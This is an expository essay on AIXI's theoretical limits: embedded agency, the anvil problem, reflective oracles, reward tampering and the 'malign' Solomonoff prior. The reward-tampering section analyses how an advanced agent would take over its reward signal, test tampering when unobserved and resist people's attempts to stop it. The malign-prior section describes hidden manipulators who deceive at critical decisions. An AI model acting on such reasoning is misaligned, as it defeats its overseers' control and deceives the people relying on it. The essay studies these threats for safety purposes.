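Exact Solomonoff priors agree in the limit because each dominates the other. Approximations such as context trees can lack this property. Suppose the data repeat the block 0011 forever. Trees of depth two learn the pattern, because the last two bits always determine the next one. Trees of depth one use only the last bit, which is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, so their prediction stays near 1/2 and the two predictors never converge, however much data they get. Deeper trees would fix this example, but every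 computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

The dilemma is a problem for claims of universality, but approximations don't always disagree. Two mixtures over the same finite set of trees come to agree on sequences if both give every tree some weight, but they can still disagree about actions that neither agent takes. In the two-tree example, a second agent might start with weights of 90% for the shared tree and 10% for the separate one. After 99 rewards of 1 for action 0, both agents give a probability of 0.995 that its next reward will be 1. For action 1, the first agent gives 0.7475 and the second gives 0.9455, and more data about action 0 would not close that gap.

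### AIXI as a standard of comparison

Many defenders of AIXI accept that nobody can build it. Veness and colleagues call it an "optimality notion", a definition of the best behaviour with unlimited computation. They compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Such a principle can guide the design of practical algorithms even when applying it exactly would take too long, and they offer MC-AIXI-CTW as evidence that AIXI can do this.

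This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI can't run, but it doesn't answer the objections about priors. A standard also has to determine how much an untried action is worth, and the value AIXI assigns changes with the universal machine. More computing power brings an approximation closer to the value for its own machine, whether or not that value is sensible. In the two-tree example, the calculation is already exact, and the agent still has no evidence about action 1.

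## An agent inside the world it models

Any approximation of AIXI has to run on hardware, and the world it acts on can damage that hardware, alter it or switch it off. But AIXI's formulas describe the agent and its world as two separate machines that exchange actions and percepts. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that this separation is the real flaw in the design, because it would remain even with unlimited computing power. He draws on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

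### What AIXI can't represent

AIXI can learn a lot about its own body. The defender in the dialogue proposes a scanner that reports the states of the transistors in AIXI's computer as percepts. AIXI would learn to predict the readings and connect them with its arm's movements. Bensinger answers that this doesn't change how AIXI plans. The expectimax formula takes a maximum at every future step, so AIXI plans as if it will always remember its whole history and choose the best action, whatever happens to the transistors.

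This assumption holds in every environment in AIXI's class, because environments supply only percepts and the formula supplies the actions. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment in the class, so none of them contains an exact copy of AIXI as a physical part.

An environment can, however, change what the actions do. An AIXI researcher who replied to Bensinger gives the example of a world in which action 1 starts to have the effect of action 2 after step 718. This is another environment that AIXI can learn, if the change is computable. The class also includes worlds in which actions have no effect after an anvil crushes the agent's computer. The formula still maximizes over actions at later steps, but they all lead to the same rewards, so assuming perfect choice doesn't affect the calculated value.

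AIXI can represent losing control over the world. If something changes how it chooses, such as damage that makes it reason badly, AIXI can represent this only as a change in what its actions do.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI often ask whether it would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Bensinger claims that AIXI would have badly mistaken expectations about the result, though not that it would certainly drop the anvil. If AIXI has learned that grit on its camera lens spoils its view, it might expect to see better once the camera is gone. If its robot body is clumsy, it might expect to lift heavier objects without that body. He thinks AIXI would never strongly expect its percepts to stop.

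Bensinger's argument is about program length. Every program that fits the record has produced a percept at every step so far. A program that halts when the anvil lands needs extra code for a rule it has never used, so a program without that rule is shorter. He compares this to a person who keeps getting cut and burned while trying to start a toaster, but still doesn't expect the universe to end at the next attempt.

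A commenter objected that the program without the rule may be the longer one. Suppose a program simulates physics and reads the percepts off a wire, as in Christiano's models. When the anvil crushes the simulated computer, the program needs no special rule to read whatever is left at that place, perhaps a voltage of zero forever. A program that keeps showing the laboratory has to make an exception to its own physics, and if the exception takes 50 bits, that program has only 2^(−50) of the other's weight. Another commenter replied that every program has to single out the agent's computer anyway to read percepts from it. This is true, but the instructions for finding a wire don't determine what it carries after an anvil hits it.

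An agent with the correct physical model won't necessarily avoid the anvil. A dead wire produces a fixed percept, which includes a fixed reward. If zero volts happens to encode the highest reward, an agent that predicts the result perfectly will favor actions that make the anvil fall.

Dropping the anvil is also an untried action, so the odds between programs that predict different results from it depend on the prior. Suppose AIXI now earns r per step, and gives probability p to earning 1 per step after the anvil drops and probability 1 − p to earning 0. It drops the anvil if p is greater than r. This requires a p above 90% when r = 0.9, but only above 1% when r = 0.01.

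### Warnings, pain and souls

The defender in the dialogue suggests that an operator could train AIXI by lowering its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff, and that AIXI would generalize to other dangers. Bensinger has several objections. AIXI would learn which dangers its operators notice, so it would have no reason to avoid one that they overlook. Small punishments near the edge of a cliff also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To deter a jump, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. AIXI would also notice that punishments come from a person pressing a button, so it might test the edge when no one is there to press it.

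Losing some of its own percepts gives AIXI stronger evidence about what its destruction would do than watching a separate agent be destroyed, which leaves AIXI's percepts intact. One commenter imagined an agent that runs on several computers in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever a computer breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. After a few such losses, a simple rule predicts that if all the computers were destroyed, the agent could not see or act anywhere.

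Wyeth reports that Hutter gave a different reply in their conversations, which was that people believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. In a comment under Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth adds that Hutter thinks AIXI would build a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, much as people see their hands when they write. The model would cover all its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

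But people also feel pain. Those who can't often injure themselves seriously, for example by walking on a damaged foot until it becomes infected. The comparison with believers in souls therefore supports only a weaker claim, that an agent with a mistaken theory of its own mind can survive if it receives warnings through its rewards in time. Engineers could give AIXI such warnings by connecting sensors in its body to its reward, and AIXI could learn to avoid these signals without knowing what its body is. Pain doesn't help when the first mistake is instantly fatal, which is why Bensinger considers reward training unreliable for a robot that has to rescue climbers from cliffs.

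### When the percepts stop

AIXI's formulas already allow for percepts that stop. Bensinger discusses halting programs as something one might add to the hypothesis class, but Wyeth points out in the comments that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs stop producing output. After history H and action a, the probability missing from the mixture is

1 − Σ ξ(e | H, a),

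where the sum runs over all percepts e. Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this number as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The value formula counts only rewards that arrive, so death has the same value as a reward of 0 at every later step.

Whether 0 is attractive depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose ten steps remain and the agent has three options. Staying put earns 0.3 per step. A risky action ends the percepts at once with probability 0.2 and otherwise earns 0.5 per step. The anvil ends the percepts for certain. The first row of the table uses these rewards, and the other rows subtract 1 from the reward, or add 1 to it, at every step the agent survives.

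| Range of rewards | Stay put | Risky action | Anvil | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Risky action |
| −1 to 0 | −7 | −4 | 0 | Anvil |
| 1 to 2 | 13 | 12 | 0 | Stay put |

If the percepts could not stop, adding the same constant to every reward would not affect AIXI's choices, because every option's total would change by the same amount. Because they can stop, adding a constant can make an agent that takes moderate risks destroy itself or become too cautious. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that it can even change AIXI from suicidal to dogmatically self-preserving. If engineers represented pain as negative reward and pleasure as zero reward, they would therefore give AIXI a reason to end its percepts.

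Wyeth and Hutter have since argued that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. A program that stops producing output makes no prediction about what comes next, which is different from predicting death. A cautious agent could then assume the lowest possible reward for the missing part. On the scale from −1 to 0, the anvil would be worth −10 and the risky action 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6, compared with −7 for staying put. Under this assumption, the risky action is best on all three scales.

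The agent gets one-sided evidence about this danger, because every percept it receives counts against programs that predicted an end by then. After 100 steps, a program that gives a 10% chance of ending at each step keeps only 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of its weight relative to a program that predicted the same percepts without that risk. A program that predicts an end only after an anvil falls loses nothing, since it has predicted every percept so far as well as its rivals. Under the dialogue, Wyeth writes that the probability of an end "does eventually approach zero", but that an end can still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

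### Recomputing the intended actions

At first, Wyeth didn't accept Hutter's claim that AIXI would avoid the anvil. The two eventually found that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

As usually defined, AIXI takes its recorded actions as given and chooses the best actions it can from then on. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. If engineers use electrodes to make AIXI act badly, it will treat those actions the same way, so it won't learn that physical interference can change what it does.

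Wyeth's modified AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It looks only at its percepts and recalculates what ordinary AIXI would have done:

a*ₜ = AIXI's action after a*₁e₁…a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁.

Each intended action a* depends on the earlier ones, so the agent computes them in order from the first step. AIXI must break ties by a fixed rule for the intended actions to be uniquely determined. If nobody has interfered, the intended actions are the same as the actual ones, and the modification changes nothing. If somebody has interfered, the percepts may not fit the intended actions, and the agent has to find an environment that explains the mismatch.

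Suppose a robot arm moves left or right and a camera shows which way it went. Moving left earns a reward of 1, and moving right earns 0. While a visible magnet sits on the agent's computer, the computer outputs the opposite of the action the agent has chosen. Suppose only two programs remain. In program N, which is 10 bits long, the arm always follows the chosen action. In program T, which is 15 bits long, the arm does the opposite while the magnet is there. The prior therefore gives N 32 times the weight of T. At the first step with the magnet, the agent chooses left, the arm moves right, and the reward is 0.

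| Agent | Action it conditions on | Movement it sees | Weight of N | Weight of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before this step | – | – | 97% | 3% |
| Ordinary AIXI | Right | Right | 100% | 0% |
| Modified AIXI | Left | Right | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary AIXI concludes that the magnet has no effect, because the arm's movement matched the recorded action. It chooses left at every later step and never earns any reward. The modified agent chooses right from then on, so the arm moves left. Over ten steps with the magnet in place, the modified agent earns a total reward of 9.

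Wyeth's theorem covers interference of this kind in general. Let f(b | H, a) be the probability that the world receives action b when the agent tries to take action a after the actual history H. For any environment μ, define a new environment that includes the interference:

μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ b₁…bₜ) · f(b₁ | a₁) · f(b₂ | b₁e₁, a₂) · …,

where the sum runs over all sequences b₁…bₜ of actions the world might receive. The theorem then states that

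P(e₁…eₜ | modified AIXI in μ, with interference f) = P(e₁…eₜ | ordinary AIXI in μ_f).

The modified agent receives any sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI that nobody interferes with, in a world whose rules include the interference. The two therefore have the same expected reward. The probabilities are equal because the modified agent's intended actions depend only on its percepts. For a given sequence of percepts, those actions are exactly a*₁…a*ₜ, and adding up the probabilities of everything that f could turn them into gives the definition of μ_f. In the example, ordinary AIXI in a world with a reversing magnet would also earn 0 once and then 1 nine times.

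Wyeth concludes that the modified agent deals with computable interference optimally, by the standard of AIXI's own prior.

The step from magnets to anvils is informal and isn't part of the theorem. Wyeth imagines that engineers first let the agent observe the world and tamper with its computer in harmless ways. Programs that explain the tampering through the physics of the computer then gain weight. A simple program of this kind should predict that crushing the computer would interfere with every later action, possibly leaving a reward of 0 forever. The agent would avoid the anvil without representing its choices as products of the computer. The argument assumes that the simplest explanation of mild tampering also covers total destruction, which seems likely but isn't proved.

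It also assumes that the agent's memory of its percepts is intact. The interference f changes only actions, so it doesn't cover a case Bensinger had already worried about, in which tampering makes AIXI forget the tampering. A real agent would only approximate a*. With a faster computer, it might find that its past actions differ from those it would choose now and treat them as the result of interference. Wyeth suggests that this could lead the agent to seek more computing power, but he couldn't prove this. Predicting an upgrade may be harder than predicting damage, since the agent would have to work out what a more capable version of itself would do.

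### Reflective oracles

The modified agent still has no hypothesis that contains an agent like itself, which is a problem when it meets one. AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict its percepts only if its prior gives the true environment positive weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players of a repeated game meet this condition, they come to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. But two copies of AIXI fail the condition, because each is too hard to compute to appear in the other's hypotheses.

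Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a two-player example to explain why. If player 2 adds player 1's best policy to its hypotheses, its mixture changes, which may change its own best policy. Player 1 then has to add that new policy, which can change player 1's best policy, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best policies for mixtures over that same class.

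A reflective oracle makes such a class possible. Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, such as whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

To avoid contradictions, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can meet all these demands at once.

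An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. The values V(0) and V(1) lie between 0 and 1, so some machine can output 1 with probability

½ · [1 + V(1) − V(0)].

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if the values are 0.5 for action 0 and 0.545 for action 1, the probability is 0.5225. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if so. When the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

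The agent is now a machine that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the same class as its hypotheses. In 2016, Leike and two co-authors used this to build a class that contains all computable policies and the best policies for Bayesian agents whose priors cover that class. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. These agents can learn to predict one another, but only on-policy, meaning for the actions they actually take, so they can still act badly in an unknown environment. Leike and his co-authors proved that agents that use Thompson sampling do reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in unknown environments.

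One drawback of reflective oracles is that there is more than one of them. Suppose a machine asks the oracle a yes-or-no question about its own output, then outputs whatever the answer implies. The oracle can consistently answer yes, answer no or toss a fair coin. The agent's beliefs therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of oracle as well as the choice of universal machine.

Second, the oracle has to answer questions about machines that never produce output, and it may divide their missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. When a program stops producing percepts, later percepts therefore still get probabilities, although the program never predicted them. This removes the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret as death, so death has to be represented by a particular percept instead.

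### Universes that contain the agent

Reflective oracles let AIXI consider hypotheses that contain agents as powerful as itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes the agent's actions in that world. Its hypotheses are universes that assign probabilities to actions and percepts together, and its agents condition on their own actions, as joint AIXI does. Unlike joint AIXI, it uses an oracle to make the hypothesis class large enough to contain the agent. The true universe then has positive weight, so the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions become accurate.

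Because an action counts as evidence, an agent can learn something about similar agents from its own choice. Suppose two agents each choose once whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 0.6, and if neither does, each gets 0.2. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets a higher reward by refusing to cooperate. But if the other agent is an exact copy, the two will do the same thing, so an agent that conditions on its own action expects 0.6 for cooperating and 0.2 for refusing.

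Cooperating can be better even if the agent isn't certain that it faces a copy. Let c be the probability that it does, and suppose that a different agent would cooperate half the time. If the agent's own action doesn't change c, cooperating is worth 0.6c + 0.3(1 − c) and refusing is worth 0.2c + 0.6(1 − c). Cooperating is better if c is above 3/7, or about 43%.

A simplicity prior makes copies of an agent more likely than one might expect. Describing two unrelated 100-bit agents takes about 200 bits, while describing two copies of one such agent takes about 100 bits plus a short instruction to use the same program twice. The paper proves that for every universal machine, the Solomonoff prior over universes links some policies and environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

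The paper also introduces an alternative to reflective oracles called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about the predictions of the universal mixture over machines that use this oracle. It leaves missing probability out of the mixture instead of dividing it up arbitrarily, so the agent can interpret this probability as the chance that the universe, including itself, ceases to exist. However, all agents that use the oracle must have the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can plan only approximately and only a limited number of steps ahead.

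Like Self-AIXI, an agent with limited planning uses predictions of its own behaviour for the steps beyond its plan. This gives it a way, which AIXI lacks, to represent damage to its own judgement. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now, but predicts that doing so will damage its computer. If it refuses, it gets 0.4 and stays intact. At each of the next two steps, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. An intact agent always chooses the right action, while a damaged one does so only 10% of the time.

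| Actions the agent plans, including the present one | Value of accepting damage | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 2.6 | 2.4 |

The agent that plans furthest mistakenly ignores the predicted damage because it assumes, as AIXI does, that it will be free to choose the best action at each step of its plan.

The paper adapts the dogmatic prior to show a problem with short plans. With a suitable universal machine, an agent that always plans the same number of steps may never come to act optimally by its own beliefs. This result also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their off-policy condition holds except in exotic cases. The positive result for the new oracle requires the number of planned steps to grow without limit. Such agents approach an equilibrium in which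 each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, and what happens almost never contradicts those beliefs. But as their plans get longer, they ignore longer periods of predicted bad judgement. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the predictions about damage remain untested as long as the agent avoids it.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier proposed a definition, space-time embedded intelligence, that removes the boundary altogether. Wyeth thinks it may be the closest so far to a satisfactory theory of embedded agents. Under this definition, designers choose a program of limited length and place it in the world. From then on, the world runs the program, limits its time and memory, and may rewrite or destroy it. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility over the whole future, according to the designers' prior over worlds.

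This definition can favor programs that avoid anvils even if they have no concept of death. Suppose the designers' prior gives a 95% probability that dropping the anvil would destroy the program and leave a utility of 0, and a 5% probability that it would lead to a utility of 1. A program that drops the anvil scores 0.05, so a program that leaves it alone and gets a utility of 0.5 is better, even if it does so from blind habit. However, the definition doesn't specify how an embedded agent should reason. It ranks programs from the outside, and someone with enough computing power has to search through them before the chosen one runs.

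## Reward tampering and manipulative hypotheses

An agent inside the world can also interfere with the equipment that delivers its reward. In AIXI's formulas, the reward is a number that arrives with each percept, and the formulas don't specify what that number was supposed to measure. A program can therefore predict every reward so far and still lead the agent to do something its engineers never wanted.

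### Two models of one reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses the example of a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera reads as its reward. The agent's rewards fit both a display model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a camera model, in which it is whatever number the camera reads.

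While the camera has a clear view of the box, the two models make the same predictions, so their relative odds don't change. But if the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the lens, the display model predicts that the paper won't affect the reward, while the camera model predicts that the reward will become 1.

The camera model is correct, because AIXI's reward does come from the camera. An agent that expects the paper to work therefore understands its situation better than one that doesn't. The engineers were relying on the agent to believe, falsely, that the paper wouldn't work.

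The camera model may also be the shorter one. If the agent's observations include the camera's picture, every program that fits the data must already produce that picture. The camera model can then compute the reward from the picture, whereas the display model needs a second rule to find the box.

One attempt with the paper would refute the display model. It is harder to convince the agent that the signal isn't the goal. Suppose the engineers catch the agent with the paper and send a reward of 0 by hand. That contradicts the camera model, but it fits a third model, in which the reward is whatever number reaches the agent's memory. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has a reason to take control of the signal, a behavior often called wireheading.

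### Why the agent would run the test

The argument doesn't hold for every agent. Cohen and colleagues state the assumptions it depends on, and the right-hand column of the table shows what follows if one is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its world | It may never consider the camera model |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It may not bother to test |
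| Its prior does not strongly favour the display model | The test may never look worthwhile |
| The test costs little under either model | The possible loss may outweigh the gain |
| An agent with many possible actions can probably find a way to secure its reward | Tampering may not last |
| An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | People may be able to stop it |

Some numbers show how the third and fourth assumptions work. Suppose the display shows 0.6 at every step when the agent does its job, and 0.5 at a step it spends holding up the paper. Under the display model, one test costs 0.1. Under the camera model, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain 0.4 at every remaining step. If the camera model has weight p and m steps remain, testing changes the expected total reward by

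0.4 · p · m − 0.1 · (1 − p).

This is positive when m exceeds (1 − p)/(4p). If the camera model is 10 bits longer than the display model, the agent runs the test when it has more than 256 steps ahead. With a million steps ahead, the camera model has to be at least 22 bits longer to prevent the test. Engineers who rely on the prior for protection therefore need a larger difference in length between the two models when the agent plans further ahead.

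A permanent penalty would remove the effect of the horizon, as in the earlier example with programs B and C. If the display model predicts that the agent will lose all later reward for touching the camera, testing is worth p · m and working is worth 0.6 · m, so the agent tests only if p is above 0.6. But engineers can impose that penalty only if they notice the test, so the agent has a reason to test when nobody is watching.

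After a successful test, the agent's main remaining risk is that someone removes the paper. If a million steps remain, reducing that risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth up to 9,000 units of reward, so the agent would put a lot of effort into it. According to a University of Oxford article, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the research paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. This conclusion depends on the last two assumptions, which are guesses about what such an agent could do. The preference for testing follows from the first four assumptions and the arithmetic.

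AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so the common objection that a trained system may not optimize reward doesn't apply to it. The objection, which comes up in Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, could be true of many other systems. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, and the system might end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular.

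### Remedies for reward tampering

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, the rule that turns the state of the world into a reward. The agent predicts the results of a plan, including any changes to that rule, but evaluates those results with its current rule. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the rule to give a reward of 1 for everything. Putting the piece of paper in front of the camera is a different kind of tampering, because it leaves the rule unchanged and gives it false input.

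A more thorough change would be to ignore the reward signal and assign utilities to the states that a program represents. If the utility is the number on the modelled box, holding up the paper is useless under both models. But the engineers then have to specify "the number on the box" for every program in the mixture, and programs have no common format for representing it. Two programs could also give the same percepts after every possible sequence of actions but represent different states for a box that the agent never sees. No experiment could change the relative odds of these programs, so the agent's choice would always depend on the prior.

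Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches and have concerns about each. One is risk aversion, as in a pessimistic agent that rates a plan by the lowest value any plausible model gives it. With ten steps left, working is worth 6 under both models, while testing is worth 5.9 under the display model and 10 under the camera model. The pessimistic agent keeps working because 6 is more than 5.9. Since it never tests, the odds between the models never change, and the false display model continues to protect people. This protection ends if a sheet of paper blows in front of the lens, or if the display model starts with too little weight to count as plausible. Pessimism also discourages useful actions that the agent hasn't tried.

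A myopic agent maximizes only its next few rewards. If it looks 12 steps ahead, it won't run a test that needs more than 256 steps to gain more reward than it loses. But if the two models have equal weight, the test does so within a single step. Quantilization limits how hard the agent optimizes by making it choose at random among, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take. If a person would tamper with probability one in a million, the agent tampers with probability at most one in 10,000. This makes tampering rare, but it also keeps the agent close to what people already do.

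In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward signal and infers people's goals from their behaviour. Different goals combined with different mistakes can explain the same behaviour. Someone who sells a share just before its price rises may have needed the money or may have misjudged the market.

The fifth approach is imitation. An agent that predicts what a person would do and then does it has no reward to tamper with. But it depends entirely on its predictions, and Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal mixture's predictions may be open to manipulation.

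### Universes inside the prior

Christiano claims that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that some of its short programs contain intelligent beings who would distort its predictions for their own purposes. Xu sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose someone uses the mixture to predict what a person will type. A program could do this by simulating the person's room, the whole Earth or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copy their results. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so simulating a whole universe adds to the penalty only through the bits needed to describe it.

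A program for predicting our world might be shorter if it simulated a simpler universe, even though the extra step seems wasteful. Xu illustrates this with an imagined version of the Python programming language that ignores every character of code unless it appears ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs any quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest program for most tasks would use that command, bypassing any safety features of the new language.

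Such a universe could have a very short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output might take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Nobody has found a starting pattern this small that leads to intelligent life. He estimates that identifying one important decision would take far more information, a megabyte or more.

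According to the rest of the argument, the inhabitants would discover that their physics is simple and realize that their universe contributes to the mixture. They would simulate other universes and find places where someone uses the mixture to make an important decision. They would then reproduce that person's data at a spot in their own universe that a short program might read. They would keep their output accurate until the decision, and then change it.

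Inhabitants who want influence can also ignore almost all possible data and concentrate on the cases that matter to them, whereas an ordinary physical hypothesis needs bits to locate one camera among everything in the universe. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and one decision in a thousand. Together these give their hypothesis an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, although he says he is unsure of the figure for universes.

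### Comparing the description lengths

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) uses the name Predictoria for the universe that contains the predictor and Adversaria for the one that contains the manipulators. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who had replied to Wyeth's earlier rejection of the argument. Dai assumes for simplicity that the two universes have the same laws.

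| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Copy inside Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Length of the laws | The same |
| Starting conditions | Those of Predictoria | Those of Adversaria |
| Pointer | To the predictor's planet | To the simulated copy |

The laws add the same length to both programs, so they cancel. Adversaria's computers and its inhabitants' plans don't appear in the table because they develop from the starting conditions when the program runs. If the two sets of starting conditions have about the same length, the lengths of the pointers determine which program has more weight. For example, if the pointer to the real planet takes 300 bits and the pointer to the copy takes 290, the program that points to the copy has 1,024 times the weight of the other. If the pointer to the copy takes 310 bits instead, the program that points to the real planet has 1,024 times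 the weight.

Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with roughly the weight of the real Predictoria. The number of copies alone doesn't justify this assumption. Picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so each copy has only a trillionth of the weight of a program that points to the whole group, and all the copies together have only the weight of that program. In the comments under his post, Wyeth also notes that a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one.

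Wyeth first objected that the pointer to the copy must also pick out the right planet, so Adversaria only makes the hypothesis longer. He now thinks Adversaria may shorten the pointer. Under the Solomonoff prior, a stream of data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an ordinary hypothesis needs bits to place its sensors on a robot or a brain. Adversaria would simulate only decision makers, so the pointer could omit most of that information. Wyeth doesn't know whether describing Adversaria takes more bits than the shorter pointer saves, but he thinks the difference can't be large.

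This also changed his view of whether the effect counts as an attack. He used to think that people should take simulations seriously if the best available prior gave them substantial weight. But people know that any predictor in our universe is a physical part of it, while Solomonoff's predictor assigns low probability to running on a computer and receiving a robot's data. Manipulators can exploit this.

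Very little of this is proved. It follows from the definitions that every computable universe has positive weight and that equivalent programs keep their prior odds. But it is conjecture that Adversaria exists among the very short programs, that intelligent life arises there early enough for a short pointer to reach it, and that its inhabitants have the computing power and the desire to interfere. Predictoria must also be simple enough for Adversaria's inhabitants to simulate, and Predictoria's residents must be able to guess what Adversaria wants, or the threat of interference can't guide their actions. Wyeth concludes only that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed".

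### Controlling an output that nobody inside can see

A critic argues in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* and the comments below it that inhabitants of a simulated universe can study its physics but not the instruction that reads the output. Suppose the program is a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities. However intelligent the inhabitants are, the physics gives them no evidence about which one is correct, so a correct guess takes about 127 bits.

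Christiano replied that the ordinary hypothesis has the same problem. Very few output rules happen to record what one particular camera sees. The inhabitants can ignore rules they can't influence and try many of the others at once. They could encode the data in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in their universe or in a vast number of cameras. He believes far more rules would read one of these signals than would read a camera built by people who weren't trying to send anything.

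He also thinks the attempt would take few resources. If a civilization has a 1% chance of trying, the program's weight falls by about 7 bits. The critic answered that sensible agents don't bet on guesses they can never check, and that if every step needs a few bits of luck instead of good reasons, the inhabitants' intelligence explains very little of the result.

Christiano is right that 127 bits are a handicap only if the camera takes fewer bits to specify. But the dispute depends on the ratio of output rules that would read a camera to those that would read a deliberate signal, and neither of them calculates it.

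### Costs and rivals

The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize programs for running time, but running time matters to the inhabitants, who could use their computers for other things. Xu replies that a civilization only has to study other universes once and can then influence many of them. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a related doubt: the manipulators have to predict what the mixture will do without having the computing power to run it. A commenter replied that the same problem can usually be solved by several methods that require very different amounts of computation. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first billion numbers without adding them up. This shows that some problems have shortcuts, but not that the universal mixture has one.

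Manipulators with opposite aims might cancel each other out, as the bonuses and penalties for trigger strings might. Xu expects little cancellation, because a single simple universe may outweigh all the others. Even 100 equally strong rivals could agree that each will act with a probability of 1%. Exactly one would then act about 37% of the time. Christiano suggests that they might strike bargains instead. Both ideas require civilizations that can't communicate to work out each other's plans. Wyeth lists this among the obstacles, because such reasoning seems to need the universal mixture, which no computable universe can run.

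Xu also considers changing the prior. A speed prior penalizes running time, so a program that runs for 2^200 steps might receive a 200-bit penalty. Slow universes would then lose most of their influence, though universes that produce fast manipulators could still matter. Another option is to choose the universal machine using detailed historical data, so that manipulators would have to simulate that history to find out which prior they were trying to influence.

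### What a wrong prediction costs

A program that predicts a departure from ordinary physics loses all its weight if the departure doesn't happen. This is the best-established reply, because it follows from the error bounds. If a 1,000-bit program generates the true sequence, any number of manipulators can together cause at most about 1,000 wrong guesses.

Such a bound limits the number of errors but not their timing, as a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out. Manipulators can predict correctly for a century, then make their one error when it will do the most damage. Dai adds that Adversaria can stop a simulation after it departs and start another from the latest state of Predictoria, so some copies always agree with all the data so far.

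Wyeth thinks the danger still declines. A complete hypothesis has to specify when the departure happens, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than one in a thousand of the first 2^30 steps can have a description shorter than 20 bits, because there are fewer than 2^20 such descriptions. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and the moments with short descriptions may be the important ones.

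Xu argues that manipulative programs don't have to be longer than honest ones. The inhabitants decide when to switch from good predictions to bad ones, so the program doesn't need extra code for the switch. This is correct for a single simulation. But if Adversaria runs many copies that switch at different times, the bits that identify a copy also specify when it switches.

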